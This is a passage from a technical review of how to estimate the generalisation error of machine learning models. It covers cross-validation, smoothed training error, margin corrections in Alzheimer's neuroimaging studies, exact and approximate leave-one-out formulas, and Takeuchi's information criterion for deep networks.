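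There is little evidence on neural networks. The benchmark included only one kind, a multilayer perceptron tuned automatically and trained on 5,000 examples. Nested cross-validation with three repetitions did notably worse on it than on the simpler models, and built-in limits meant to catch implausible values determined almost all the standard errors on it. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suspect that three repetitions were too few, but three already take 75 training runs, and the recommended 25 would take 625. They also found that even the best methods tended to do worse when the fitting procedure was more random.

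### Why cross-validation can't tell whether the final model is a lucky one

An interval can have the right width without showing how this particular model compares with others from the same procedure. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues proved that the cross-validation estimate is independent of the final model's true error, given the inputs. Cross-validation on a new dataset with the same inputs and fresh labels would therefore estimate the original model's error just as well as cross-validation on the original dataset.

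The proof uses the standard fact that, in linear regression, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals (the differences between the labels and the fitted values). The true error depends only on the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. An unlucky set of labels can therefore give unusually bad coefficients that the residuals do not reveal. In the variance formula from the first section, the covariance between the estimate and the true error contributes almost nothing, so variation in the model's true error adds to the typical gap between the two.

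The theorem doesn't cover deep networks. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate followed the particular model's error, but only weakly, and the same was true of regularised models. Nested cross-validation still targets the final model's error because Bates and colleagues found a usable formula for it. The choice of target made little practical difference in the Munich benchmark, where each method covered the two targets about equally often.

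### Random seeds and repeated cross-validation

With deep networks, the random seed is another source of variation. In five-fold cross-validation, the fold models normally have five different seeds, and the final model has a sixth. Suppose the true error varies between seeds with standard deviation s, which is the same for the fold models and the final model. Then the average true error of the five fold models has a standard deviation of s/√5, the final model's true error has a standard deviation of s, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.1s.

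Jordan's measurements, described in the first section, imply very different consequences for different networks:

| Network | Variation in true error between seeds (s) | Resulting uncertainty in five-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2 points | 2.2 points |

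For the image classifier, the variation caused by the random seed is negligible next to a sampling error of 1.5 points. For BERT-large, seed variation is larger than sampling error, and most of it comes from the final model's seed, so more folds or repetitions would barely reduce it. Testing the final network on held-out data would show whether it had a bad seed.

Repeated cross-validation divides the same examples into new folds, retrains with new seeds and averages the results. This reduces the noise from the fold assignment and the fold models' seeds. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the choice of the 400 examples contributes 1.5 points, a single run has a standard error of 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it to 1.53, and no number of runs can lower it below 1.5. Repetition also doesn't change the bias from training on fewer examples.

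Repeating cross-validation reduces uncertainty less than it appears to. If a developer runs it 100 times and divides the standard deviation of the results by √100, the standard error is tiny, but it measures only how precisely the developer knows the average over all possible splits of this dataset. The 1/9 in the corrected resampled-t method roughly accounts for the remaining uncertainty, and it stays the same however many splits the developer adds.

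### The low variance of training error

Training error often varies much less than a cross-validation estimate. An interpolating network's training error is zero on every dataset, so it has no variance. But if the network's true error is 10%, training error is off by 10 points every time, compared with about 1.7 points for five-fold cross-validation on 400 examples in the earlier calculation.

Low variance is an advantage only when the bias is also small, as it is for the stable models on which intervals around the training error are valid. The bias is also small for the majority rule. On 100 coin-flip labels, its training error averages about 46%, slightly below the true error of 50%. Nachum and colleagues show that the RMS error of this estimate is only 5 points, the same as for an independent validation set of 100 examples and a third of the figure for leave-one-out. The rule has little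 room to overfit because it can only choose between two constant predictions, whereas a network that can fit 50,000 random labels has far more.

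## How does corrected training error compare with cross-validation on the same data?

Training error needs no retraining and varies little between datasets, so a way to remove its bias with little computation would make it a strong alternative to cross-validation. Some early comparisons came from genomics, because studies there often had a few dozen patients and thousands of genes. In 2004, Braga-Neto and Dougherty found on gene-expression data that cross-validation was much less biased than training error, but varied so much in small samples that a single estimate was unreliable. Ghane and Braga-Neto still cite this finding. In 2005, Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer found that for classifiers that first pick useful genes from thousands of candidates, training error was seriously biased and cross-validation was among the most accurate methods. Picking genes because they match the labels is itself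 a form of fitting, so a correction has to account for that step too.

### Spreading each training point into a cloud

Braga-Neto and Dougherty also proposed a correction in 2004, called bolstered or smoothed resubstitution. Plain training error counts a point as correct even if it lies only just on the right side of the boundary between classes. The smoothed version replaces each training point with a cloud of nearby points that share its label, and counts the fraction of the cloud that the classifier gets wrong. With pᵢ as the probability density of the cloud around xᵢ, the estimate is

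$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_{\{x:\,f(x)\neq y_i\}} p_i(x)\,dx$$

For a neural network, nobody can solve this integral exactly. The developer instead draws M random points xᵢ₁, …, xᵢ_M from each cloud and counts the mistakes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{smooth}} \approx \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{ij})\neq y_i\big]$$

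For a linear classifier and a round Gaussian cloud, each training point's contribution to the error has an exact formula. If the cloud's standard deviation is σ, a point counts as 0.16 of a mistake when it is σ from the boundary on the right side, 0.5 when it is on the boundary, and 0.84 when it is σ from the boundary on the wrong side.

The width of the clouds determines the bias. Very narrow clouds give the plain training error, while very wide ones make the estimate pessimistic. The 2004 rule sets the width separately for each class, using the average distance d̂ from a training point to its nearest neighbour in the same class:

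$$\sigma = \frac{\hat d}{\alpha_d}$$

Here α_d is the median distance of points from the centre of a standard Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. It is 0.674 in one dimension, 1.177 in two and 2.086 in five. Half of each cloud then lies within d̂ of its centre, so a typical simulated point is about as far from the original as a real neighbour would be.

A distance that works in two dimensions can be useless in hundreds. One-nearest-neighbour classification gives a new point the label of the closest training point. Suppose the nearest training point with a different label is also at distance d̂. The classifier then gets a simulated point wrong if it has moved more than halfway towards that neighbour. In two dimensions, halfway is 0.59σ, and 28% of the cloud lies beyond it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so α_d is about 28 and halfway is 14σ, which a simulated point almost never reaches. The smoothed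 estimate would then be close to zero even if the labels were random.

### Small samples and simple classifiers

Ghane and Braga-Neto compared smoothing with ten-fold cross-validation and a bootstrap method, which trains on random resamples of the data and tests on the examples left out. They used artificial data with two classes and ten features, four of which were noise. They generated 200 datasets at each of five sizes, from 20 to 100 examples, and approximated each classifier's true error with 5,000 new examples.

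Plain training error was far too low in the smallest samples, while cross-validation and the bootstrap were too high on average. The smoothed estimates varied less than cross-validation and the bootstrap, and had a lower RMS error for three of the four classifiers (a linear support vector machine, a nonlinear one and a decision tree). The most accurate smoothed estimate overall also accounted for how many of the three nearest training labels disagreed with the classifier's prediction.

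The exception was three-nearest-neighbour classification, where smoothing left the estimate too low. A variant called semi-bolstering, which spreads only the correctly classified points into clouds and counts each misclassified point as one full error, worked much better. Ghane and Braga-Neto recommend it in the 2022 journal version for very complex classifiers that overfit. However, an interpolating network makes no errors on its training points, so semi-bolstering and ordinary smoothing give it the same estimate.

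Smoothing was not faster than cross-validation in these tests. With 100 examples and a linear support vector machine, smoothing took 41 milliseconds, ten-fold cross-validation took 18, and the bootstrap took 295. But those classifiers train almost instantly. For a deep network, 100 noisy copies of each image require 100 forward passes per image, while training for 100 epochs takes as much computation as about 300 forward passes per image. Smoothing would therefore take about a third of the computation of one training run, and ten-fold cross-validation would take about as much as nine runs.

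Ghane and Braga-Neto also proved that, for two classes, such estimates approach the true error as the dataset grows, if the VC dimension is finite and the clouds shrink fast enough. Plain training error has the same property, so the theorem gives little reason to trust the corrected estimates for a deep network whose VC dimension is far larger than its training set.

### LeNet-5 on a few hundred digits

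The test on a neural network used the LeNet-5 experiment described in the first section, with 200 training sets at each size from 200 to 800 MNIST images. Because round clouds work poorly in high dimensions, Ghane and Braga-Neto gave every pixel its own amount of noise. For each digit and pixel position, they measured the average gap between a pixel's value and the closest value at that position in another image of the same digit. They divided this average by 0.674 to get the standard deviation of the noise. A corner pixel that is black in every image of a digit therefore gets no noise.

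Smoothing with 100 noisy copies of each image removed part of the optimism of training error. The smoothed estimate varied more than plain training error but had a lower RMS error. Two versions that relied on the labels of the 11 nearest images were too high, probably because 200 images contain only about 20 of each digit, so the 11 nearest often include other digits.

Ghane and Braga-Neto then calibrated the noise. To roughly estimate the remaining bias, they trained a network on a random 80% of the available images and tested it on the other 20%. They raised the noise from its original level in steps of 0.1 until the estimated bias stopped shrinking. This brought the actual bias close to zero. The variance rose, but the RMS error still fell substantially. Averaging the rough estimate over five random splits worked better than using one.

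The calibrated estimate was the best in the experiment, but calibration requires held-out data. Five splits take five extra training runs on 80% of the data, the same as five-fold cross-validation. Those runs already give an estimate of the true error without adding noise to the images. With 200 images, each split tests on only 40, so if the true error is 10%, each split's estimate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Some of this sampling error carries over into the calibration.

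The LeNet-5 experiment did not include cross-validation, so it can't show whether the calibrated estimate beats five-fold cross-validation with the same amount of compute. Making that comparison on all 800 training sets would have taken 4,000 short training runs of a small network.

Augmentation could lower the smoothed estimate even if the network did no better on new digits, because a network trained on noisy images learns to classify noisy copies of its training examples correctly. Ghane and Braga-Neto did not test this.

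### Extending the method to regression

*Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation* (2024) applied smoothing to models that predict numbers. Marcondes and Braga-Neto fitted polynomials to artificial data with one to three inputs and 20 to 100 examples. Smoothing only the inputs worked poorly when there were several inputs or the true relationship was curved.

This probably happens because the correct answer changes as the input moves, while the simulated points keep the original label. Suppose a perfect model's output rises by 10 for each unit of input. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input then gives the model a mean squared error of 1, though its true error is zero. The problem is milder in classification, because a small change to an image rarely changes its correct label.

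Spreading the inputs and labels together avoided much of that problem. It had the lowest RMS error in 39 of 108 settings and was among the lowest in almost all of them. Marcondes and Braga-Neto leave neural networks to future work, but they expect more overfitting in these models and so a greater benefit from smoothing.

### Adding a margin to training error on brain scans

A research group centred on the University of Granada took a different approach. Rather than change how the classifier's mistakes are counted, it added a fixed margin to the training error. Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, compared the result with ten-fold cross-validation on three datasets from Alzheimer's research:

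- ADNI has brain scans of 229 healthy people and 188 with Alzheimer's disease.
- The MCI challenge has measurements from 400 people in four equal groups, ranging from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. The two groups in between have mild cognitive impairment, which in one of them later developed into Alzheimer's.
- DIAN has measurements from 123 carriers of mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's and 123 non-carriers.

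An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, reduced the data to 20 features. For ADNI, the researchers did this separately for each of ten brain regions and combined the predictions. For cross-validation, a linear support vector machine classified people using all 20 features. For training error, partial least squares first combined the 20 features into one, using the labels to choose the combination. The table gives the accuracies on the real labels.

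| Data | Cross-validation, training folds | Cross-validation, left-out folds | Training accuracy, one feature | After subtracting the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 85.5% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| MCI challenge, healthy or Alzheimer's | 91.4% | 84.6% | 81.6% | 72.0% |
| MCI challenge, four groups | 58.2% | 44.0% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| DIAN | 73.3% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 54.4% |

The middle two columns describe different classifiers, but they agree closely, and exactly for ADNI. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues took this similarity as a point in favour of their method. The 20-feature classifier was 2 to 14 percentage points more accurate on its training folds than on the left-out folds, so its training error was optimistic, as usual. Nobody tested the one-feature classifier on held-out people. Its training accuracy could match the 20-feature classifier's cross-validated accuracy simply because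 it was less flexible and less accurate.

### What the margin leaves out

For n people and d features, the margin is

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\eta)}{2n}}, \qquad N = \sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{j}$$

where η is the allowed probability of failure, here 5%. N counts how many ways a linear classifier could split the people into two groups. It is a complexity term like those in the second section.

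With one feature, N equals 1 and the formula reduces to √(ln(2/η)/2n), which is 6.65 percentage points for the 417 people in ADNI. This is Hoeffding's two-sided margin for a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, so it doesn't allow for using the labels to choose the feature or its threshold. Treating the threshold as a second dimension would raise the margin to 10.8 points.

Applying the formula to all 20 features would raise the correction to 30.7 points. Subtracting that from the 20-feature classifier's training accuracy of 85.5% leaves about 55%, the accuracy of classifying everyone as healthy. The standard VC margin for one feature is 21.0 points for ADNI, but Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues did not use it because they considered it too conservative. For DIAN, it would be 26.6 points and reduce the accuracy from 63.0% to 36.4%, which is worse than guessing.

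Their experiments with shuffled labels test whether the smaller margin is large enough. The true accuracy on shuffled labels is 50% for two equal groups and 25% for four. In the two-group tests, average training accuracy on these labels ranged from 54% to 62%. The next table covers the tests with equal groups, including three in which the researchers split healthy people or non-carriers at random into two groups. The last column gives an estimate of how often the corrected accuracy was still above chance, assuming the results follow a bell curve. With a valid 95% margin, this would happen at most 5% of the time.

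| Test with shuffled labels | True accuracy | Training accuracy | Margin, points | Corrected accuracy | Margin too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI challenge, four groups | 25% | 33.8% | 6.8 | 27.0% | 86% |
| MCI challenge, healthy or Alzheimer's | 50% | 58.7% | 9.6 | 49.1% | 37% |
| DIAN, carriers or non-carriers | 50% | 56.4% | 8.7 | 47.8% | 16% |
| ADNI, healthy only | 50% | 59.3% | 9.0 | 50.3% | 53% |
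| MCI challenge, healthy only | 50% | 61.9% | 13.6 | 48.3% | 32% |
| DIAN, non-carriers only | 50% | 58.3% | 12.2 | 46.1% | 10% |

The margin failed too often in every test. On average, it roughly cancelled the optimism of training error, so the corrected accuracies on shuffled labels were close to chance. A margin meant for the worst case should have left them well below chance. In the four-group test, even the average corrected accuracy was above chance. That test combines several two-group classifiers, which gives it more ways to fit the labels.

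A supplementary experiment by Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues points to the cause. They extracted the features once, using the real labels, and shuffled the labels only afterwards, so the single feature could no longer adapt to the shuffling. Training accuracy fell from 33.8% to 27.1% in the four-group test, from 58.7% to 52.5% for the two MCI groups, and from 56.4% to 51.8% for DIAN. Learning the feature had therefore produced roughly three-quarters of the optimism, and the margin was easily large enough to cover the rest.

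### Why the p-values look good anyway

Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the data contained any information about the diagnosis. They used a permutation test, which compares the error on the real labels with the errors on many random shuffles of those labels. The p-value is roughly the fraction of shuffles on which the classifier does at least as well as on the real labels.

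Both methods gave a p-value of 0.001 for ADNI and for the two MCI groups. In the four-group test, the p-value was 0.004 for cross-validation and 0.001 for corrected training error. For DIAN, it was 0.082 for cross-validation, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.002 for corrected training error.

The margin doesn't affect these p-values because it adds the same amount to the error on the real labels and on every shuffled version, which leaves their order unchanged. The p-values were the same with plain training error as with the much larger VC margin added. A permutation test can use training error because the classifier has the same opportunity to overfit the shuffled labels as the real ones. The test can therefore detect a connection between scans and diagnosis, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on new patients.

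Cross-validation's weaker result for DIAN comes largely from the design of the test. The researchers compared the average accuracy on the real labels with shuffled-label accuracies from single left-out folds of about 25 people. Those single-fold accuracies had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so a lead of 13 points over their average was not unusual. An average over all ten folds would cover 246 people and have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points if the results were independent. Even if dependence between the folds doubled that, a 13-point lead would be about two standard deviations. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues also attribute cross-validation's lower power to the small test folds.

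The reported false-positive rates don't help compare the methods either, because the researchers calculated them in a way that keeps any method within the 5% limit. The rates were between 3.0% and 4.8% for cross-validation and between 3.3% and 4.4% for corrected training error. The researchers ranked each shuffled result among all the shuffled results and counted those in the best 5%. With 1,000 different values, exactly 50 fall in the best 5%, and ties can only reduce the count.

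The training-error method did save computation, since one round of ten-fold cross-validation took about as long as ten of its rounds. This matters when a permutation test needs 1,000 rounds, and the recommendation to use training error is reasonable for that purpose. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues acknowledge that their margin requires a linear final classifier, because a suitable complexity term for a whole deep network is too hard to calculate. The work appeared in a journal two years later as *A non-parametric statistical inference framework for Deep Learning in current neuroimaging* (2023).

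### Later work with upper bounds

In *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024), Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues next added a margin to the cross-validation error instead. They accept a difference between two groups only if the upper bound on the classification error is below 50%. They tested the method with linear support vector machines on simulated data and on the MCI challenge data.

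When there was no real difference between the simulated groups, ordinary ten-fold cross-validation with a permutation test still detected a difference too often. The new method kept false positives below 5%. A correctly constructed permutation test should also keep false positives to its chosen rate, and Gorriz and colleagues say their shuffled data represented the absence of an effect badly. Some of their experiments also repeated cross-validation on a single dataset with new folds. If the two groups in that dataset happen to differ by chance, most repetitions will find the same difference, so the share of repetitions that find a difference is not a false-positive rate.

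The new method is conservative partly because it corrects for overfitting twice. Its margin bounds how far a classifier's training error can fall below its true error, but testing on the left-out folds has already removed most of that gap. The double correction makes real differences harder to detect. In one simulation with several clusters in each group, the method needed about 300 people to detect a difference of three standard deviations between the groups.

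*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) again compared corrected training error with cross-validation, using simulations of linear classifiers on data in which each class contained several subgroups, some rare. When the sample was small relative to the number of subgroups and features, corrected training error could give a tighter upper bound than cross-validation and still hold as often as required. Gorriz attributes this to the fold models, which may train on few or no members of a rare subgroup, while the final model trains on the whole sample. The advantage disappeared in larger samples, and Gorriz does not propose replacing cross-validation.

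The simplest margin in that work is again Hoeffding's, which assumes independent losses. A classifier's losses on its own training examples are not independent, because it was fitted to all of them. Gorriz therefore includes a larger VC margin as a reference, to show how much fitting and testing on the same sample adds to the margin. Hoeffding's margin may still be enough in practice for a linear classifier with a few features. With 100 examples it is 12.2 percentage points, and such a classifier seldom overfits by that much.

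The gap between a deep network's training and test errors can easily exceed Hoeffding's margin. For 50,000 images, that margin is about half a percentage point, but the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels had test errors at least 14 points above their training errors.

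## What does cross-validation cost for deep networks, and can one training run replace it?

Training a network for 100 epochs takes about as much computation as 300 forward passes per example, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much as computing the output. Measuring the training error takes one more forward pass per example, which adds about 0.3%.

In k-fold cross-validation, if every model trains for the same number of epochs, the k fold models take as much computation as k − 1 full training runs, and the final model brings the total to k. If every model trains for the same number of steps, the total is k + 1 runs. Testing takes no more computation than measuring the training error, since each example is tested on only one fold model. The table gives the total computation, including the final model, as a multiple of one 100-epoch training run.

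| Estimate | Equal epochs | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 20% hold-out, then retraining on all the data | 1.8 | 2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 6 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out, 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Training the fold models in parallel on separate machines saves time but not computation. Leave-one-out on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, would need 1.2 million runs, or 137 years on one machine at one hour per run. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, note that developers use a hold-out set on such data instead. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) similarly suggests running only one of the five folds for neural networks. This gives an ordinary hold-out estimate, with its larger sampling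 error. Tuning inside every fold multiplies the computation again. Hihn (2026), in *Efficient Leakage-Free Neural Architecture Search under Leave-One-Subject-Out Evaluation*, says that a full search for each of N left-out people requires on the order of N² computation.

Nearly all of this cost comes from retraining. For some simpler models, a formula gives the exact leave-one-out result from a single fit.

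### Exact leave-one-out for linear models

In linear regression, with or without a ridge penalty, each prediction on the training set is a weighted sum of the training labels. If A is the matrix of these weights, the predictions are ŷ = Ay. The diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, or how far the prediction for that example moves when its own label rises by 1. (Multiplied by the noise variance, it is the covariance in Efron's optimism formula.)

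Suppose f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without example i. Now put the example back, but replace its label with f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the value that f₋ᵢ already predicts. The restored example adds no error to f₋ᵢ, so f₋ᵢ is still the best fit. It is therefore also the model that the full dataset would produce with this one label changed. Changing label i from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) moves the prediction by Aᵢᵢ times the change:

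$$f_{-i}(x_i) = f(x_i) + A_{ii}\big(f_{-i}(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Solving for the leave-one-out residual gives

$$y_i - f_{-i}(x_i) = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - A_{ii}}$$

An example with a leverage of 0.1 has a leave-one-out residual 11% larger than its training residual. At a leverage of 0.9, the leave-one-out residual is ten times the training residual. The argument assumes squared loss and a penalty that stays the same when one example is left out.

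Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, trace the formula to Stone's 1974 paper and extend it to multi-class classification accuracy. They write that k-fold cross-validation has no such formula. However, the same argument works with a whole fold F in place of example i. The fold's left-out residuals are then (I − A_FF)⁻¹ times its training residuals, where A_FF is the block of A for that fold and I is the identity matrix.

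### Kernel models that fit every label

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel model's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. If K is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs and λ is the penalty strength, then A = K(K + λI)⁻¹, and the leverage formula applies.

As λ shrinks to zero, a model with an invertible K comes to fit every label. The training residuals go to zero and the leverages to 1, so the formula turns into 0/0. But λ appears as a factor in both parts of the fraction and cancels:

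$$\frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - A_{ii}} = \frac{\lambda\,\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y\big]_i}{\lambda\,\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ii}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}$$

Two training points are enough to see this at work. Let each have a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and let their labels be 1 and 0. Then

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4/3 & -2/3\\ -2/3 & 4/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}y = \begin{pmatrix}4/3\\ -2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

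Dividing each entry of K⁻¹y by 4/3 gives leave-one-out residuals of 1 and −0.5. Refitting without each point in turn gives the same values. Without the first point, the model is fitted only to a label of 0 and predicts 0 everywhere, which misses the first label by 1. Without the second, it predicts 0.5 at the second point, where the label is 0.

The training error here is zero, and the leave-one-out mean squared error is 0.625. Both come from the same two examples and the same fitted model. So training data can still contain information about the true error when the training error is zero, at least if the model is simple enough for this algebra.

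### Testing the formula on very wide networks

The algebra applies to neural networks in one limiting case. A small training step on input x′ changes a network's output at x roughly in proportion to

$$K(x, x') = \sum_{w}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w}$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes as the weights change. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays fixed if the layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network on squared loss with small steps amounts to fitting a kernel model, a situation known as the kernel regime.

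Bachmann and colleagues tested the leave-one-out formula on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the kernel of an infinitely wide network with five fully connected layers. Leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to the test loss and accuracy with only about 500 training images, and closer with 20,000.

Bachmann and colleagues then repeated the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues with 20,000 images, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The model still fitted every training label, yet the leave-one-out error rose almost exactly in step with the test error. To get this match, they scored each left-out prediction against the original, clean label. A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't do that, and the plain formula would instead estimate the error on new data with equally noisy labels.

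The formula also reproduced double descent. Bachmann and colleagues tested it on 5,000 MNIST images, using a network with one hidden layer of untrained random weights. Test loss and leave-one-out loss both peaked at a width of about 5,000, where the model could first fit all the labels. Near that width, some examples have a leverage just below 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and gives them very large leave-one-out residuals.

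In a last experiment, Bachmann and colleagues took ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, froze all but the top layer, and retrained that layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The formula applies exactly because the top layer is a linear model. The table gives accuracies for these networks and, in a second pair of columns, for networks whose frozen layers had random weights.

| Network | Test, pretrained | Leave-one-out, pretrained | Test, random | Leave-one-out, random |
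|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG-16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

The largest difference is 1.8 percentage points. This result is the most useful one for a developer with a small dataset, because retraining the last layer of a pretrained network is common, and leave-one-out then takes almost no extra computation. But the method works only because the frozen layers were trained on other images. In Feldman and Zhang's frozen-layer experiment, the frozen layers were trained on the same images, so the leverage formula would have missed nearly all the memorisation.

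A related shortcut, generalised cross-validation, replaces each leverage with the average leverage. It divides the training error by the square of one minus that average, so a training error of 0.01 and an average leverage of 0.8 give an estimate of 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. *More Than a Toy* (2022) found that this estimate accurately predicts the test error of ridge regression on features taken from large trained networks, including those based on their tangent kernels.

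### What changes in finite networks

None of these experiments tested the formula on a finite network with all its layers trained. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes earlier experiments showing that a finite network's kernel comes to depend on the data during training. In an experiment in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* by Litman and Guo (2026), the difference between the current and initial kernels peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and settled at 2.4 times.

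A developer who still wants to use the formula has to choose between the initial kernel and the final one. The initial kernel does not depend on the labels, but it describes a different model from the one in use. The final kernel describes the trained network better, but it depends on every training example, including the one the formula is meant to leave out. An estimate from the final kernel is therefore likely to be optimistic, for the same reason as in Feldman and Zhang's frozen-layer experiment.

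The kernel matrix also becomes hard to store. For 50,000 images it has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For ImageNet it would take up about 11.5 terabytes.

### Approximating the effect of removing an example

For models that are not linear in their weights, statisticians approximate the leave-one-out model with a single correction to the fitted weights. Let w be the weights that minimise the average loss, gᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around w. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Taking away example i leaves a net gradient of −gᵢ/n, and one step of Newton's method gives approximately

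$$w_{-i} \approx w + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$$

This is the influence-function approximation. A more careful version, approximate leave-one-out, uses the Hessian without example i. For linear regression, that version is exact.

Both work well when the loss has one clear minimum. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Rahnama Rad and Maleki that a single Newton step approximates true leave-one-out to within its statistical error. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) finds a similar result for penalties with sharp corners, such as those that set whole groups of coefficients to zero. The approximation error is of order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, about the same as the error of leave-one-out itself.

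Influence functions can fail for interpolating models. In linear regression, the influence function multiplies the training residual by 1 + Aᵢᵢ, while the exact formula divides it by 1 − Aᵢᵢ. For a leverage of 0.1, the multipliers are nearly equal (1.10 and 1.11), but for a leverage of 0.9 they are 1.9 and 10. Since leverage never exceeds 1, the influence function can at most double a training residual. An interpolating model's training residuals are all zero, so the estimates are zero too. In the two-point example, they are 0 and 0 instead of 1 and −0.5.

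### Takeuchi's criterion

Takeuchi's information criterion, published in 1976, turns the same approximation into a correction for the training loss. Moving the weights by H⁻¹gᵢ/n changes the loss on example i by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. Averaging over all the examples gives

$$\text{corrected loss} = \text{training loss} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

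where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The criterion is therefore an approximate leave-one-out loss, and for regular models the two agree in large samples. (Naganuma and colleagues leave out the factor 1/n in their main formula, but their appendix includes it.)

The loss here must be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model is correct, H and C are equal and the trace is the number of weights, d, so the correction is d/n, as in Akaike's better-known criterion. For the earlier linear regression with 10 parameters and 100 examples, it is 0.1. With a noise variance of 1, this loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the correction matches the optimism of 0.2 in squared error.

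For a deep network, d/n is implausibly large. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has about 33 weights per CIFAR-10 image, while guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The theory also assumes a regular model, with a single best setting of its weights, and deep networks are not regular. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the kernel regime makes them regular because the kernel matrix and the curvature matrix have the same eigenvalues, but only the nonzero eigenvalues match. With more weights than training outputs, the curvature matrix computed on the training set still has flat directions, in which H has no inverse. The experiments by Naganuma and colleagues are better evidence than this argument.

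### More than 5,000 networks

Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets, varying settings such as the learning rate. Within each combination of architecture and dataset, they measured how closely the Takeuchi correction followed the gap between training and test loss.

Computing the correction exactly for ResNet-8, a small image network, would take about 200 terabytes of memory, so they used approximations. The simplest is the trace of C divided by the trace of F, where F is a stand-in for H that uses labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The table gives some of the correlations between this ratio and the gap. "Linear" means a network without nonlinear activations, and TinyMNIST has shrunken MNIST images.

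| Network and data | Weights per example | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.63 |
| Three layers with skip connections, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections, TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 269 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
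| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Naganuma and colleagues conclude that the criterion works only near the kernel regime. They judged closeness to that regime by the number of weights per example, which they acknowledge is not enough on its own, and did not measure how much the kernel changed during training. All the networks with few weights per example were also tiny and trained on TinyMNIST, so network size or the data could explain the difference just as well. To stay near the kernel regime, they left out batch normalisation and augmentation, which most image classifiers use.

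With a correlation of 0.98, the ratio shows which networks have larger gaps. It doesn't estimate the size of the gap, because its values could be ten times too high or too low.

The bigger problem is that Naganuma and colleagues computed the correction on validation data. C uses the correct labels and F uses the network's own predictions, so on held-out examples the ratio rises when the network is confident and wrong, as does the test loss. Some of the high correlation may therefore come from the held-out labels rather than the theory. On the training data of an interpolating network, the gradients under squared loss are all zero, so C is zero and the criterion reduces to the training error.

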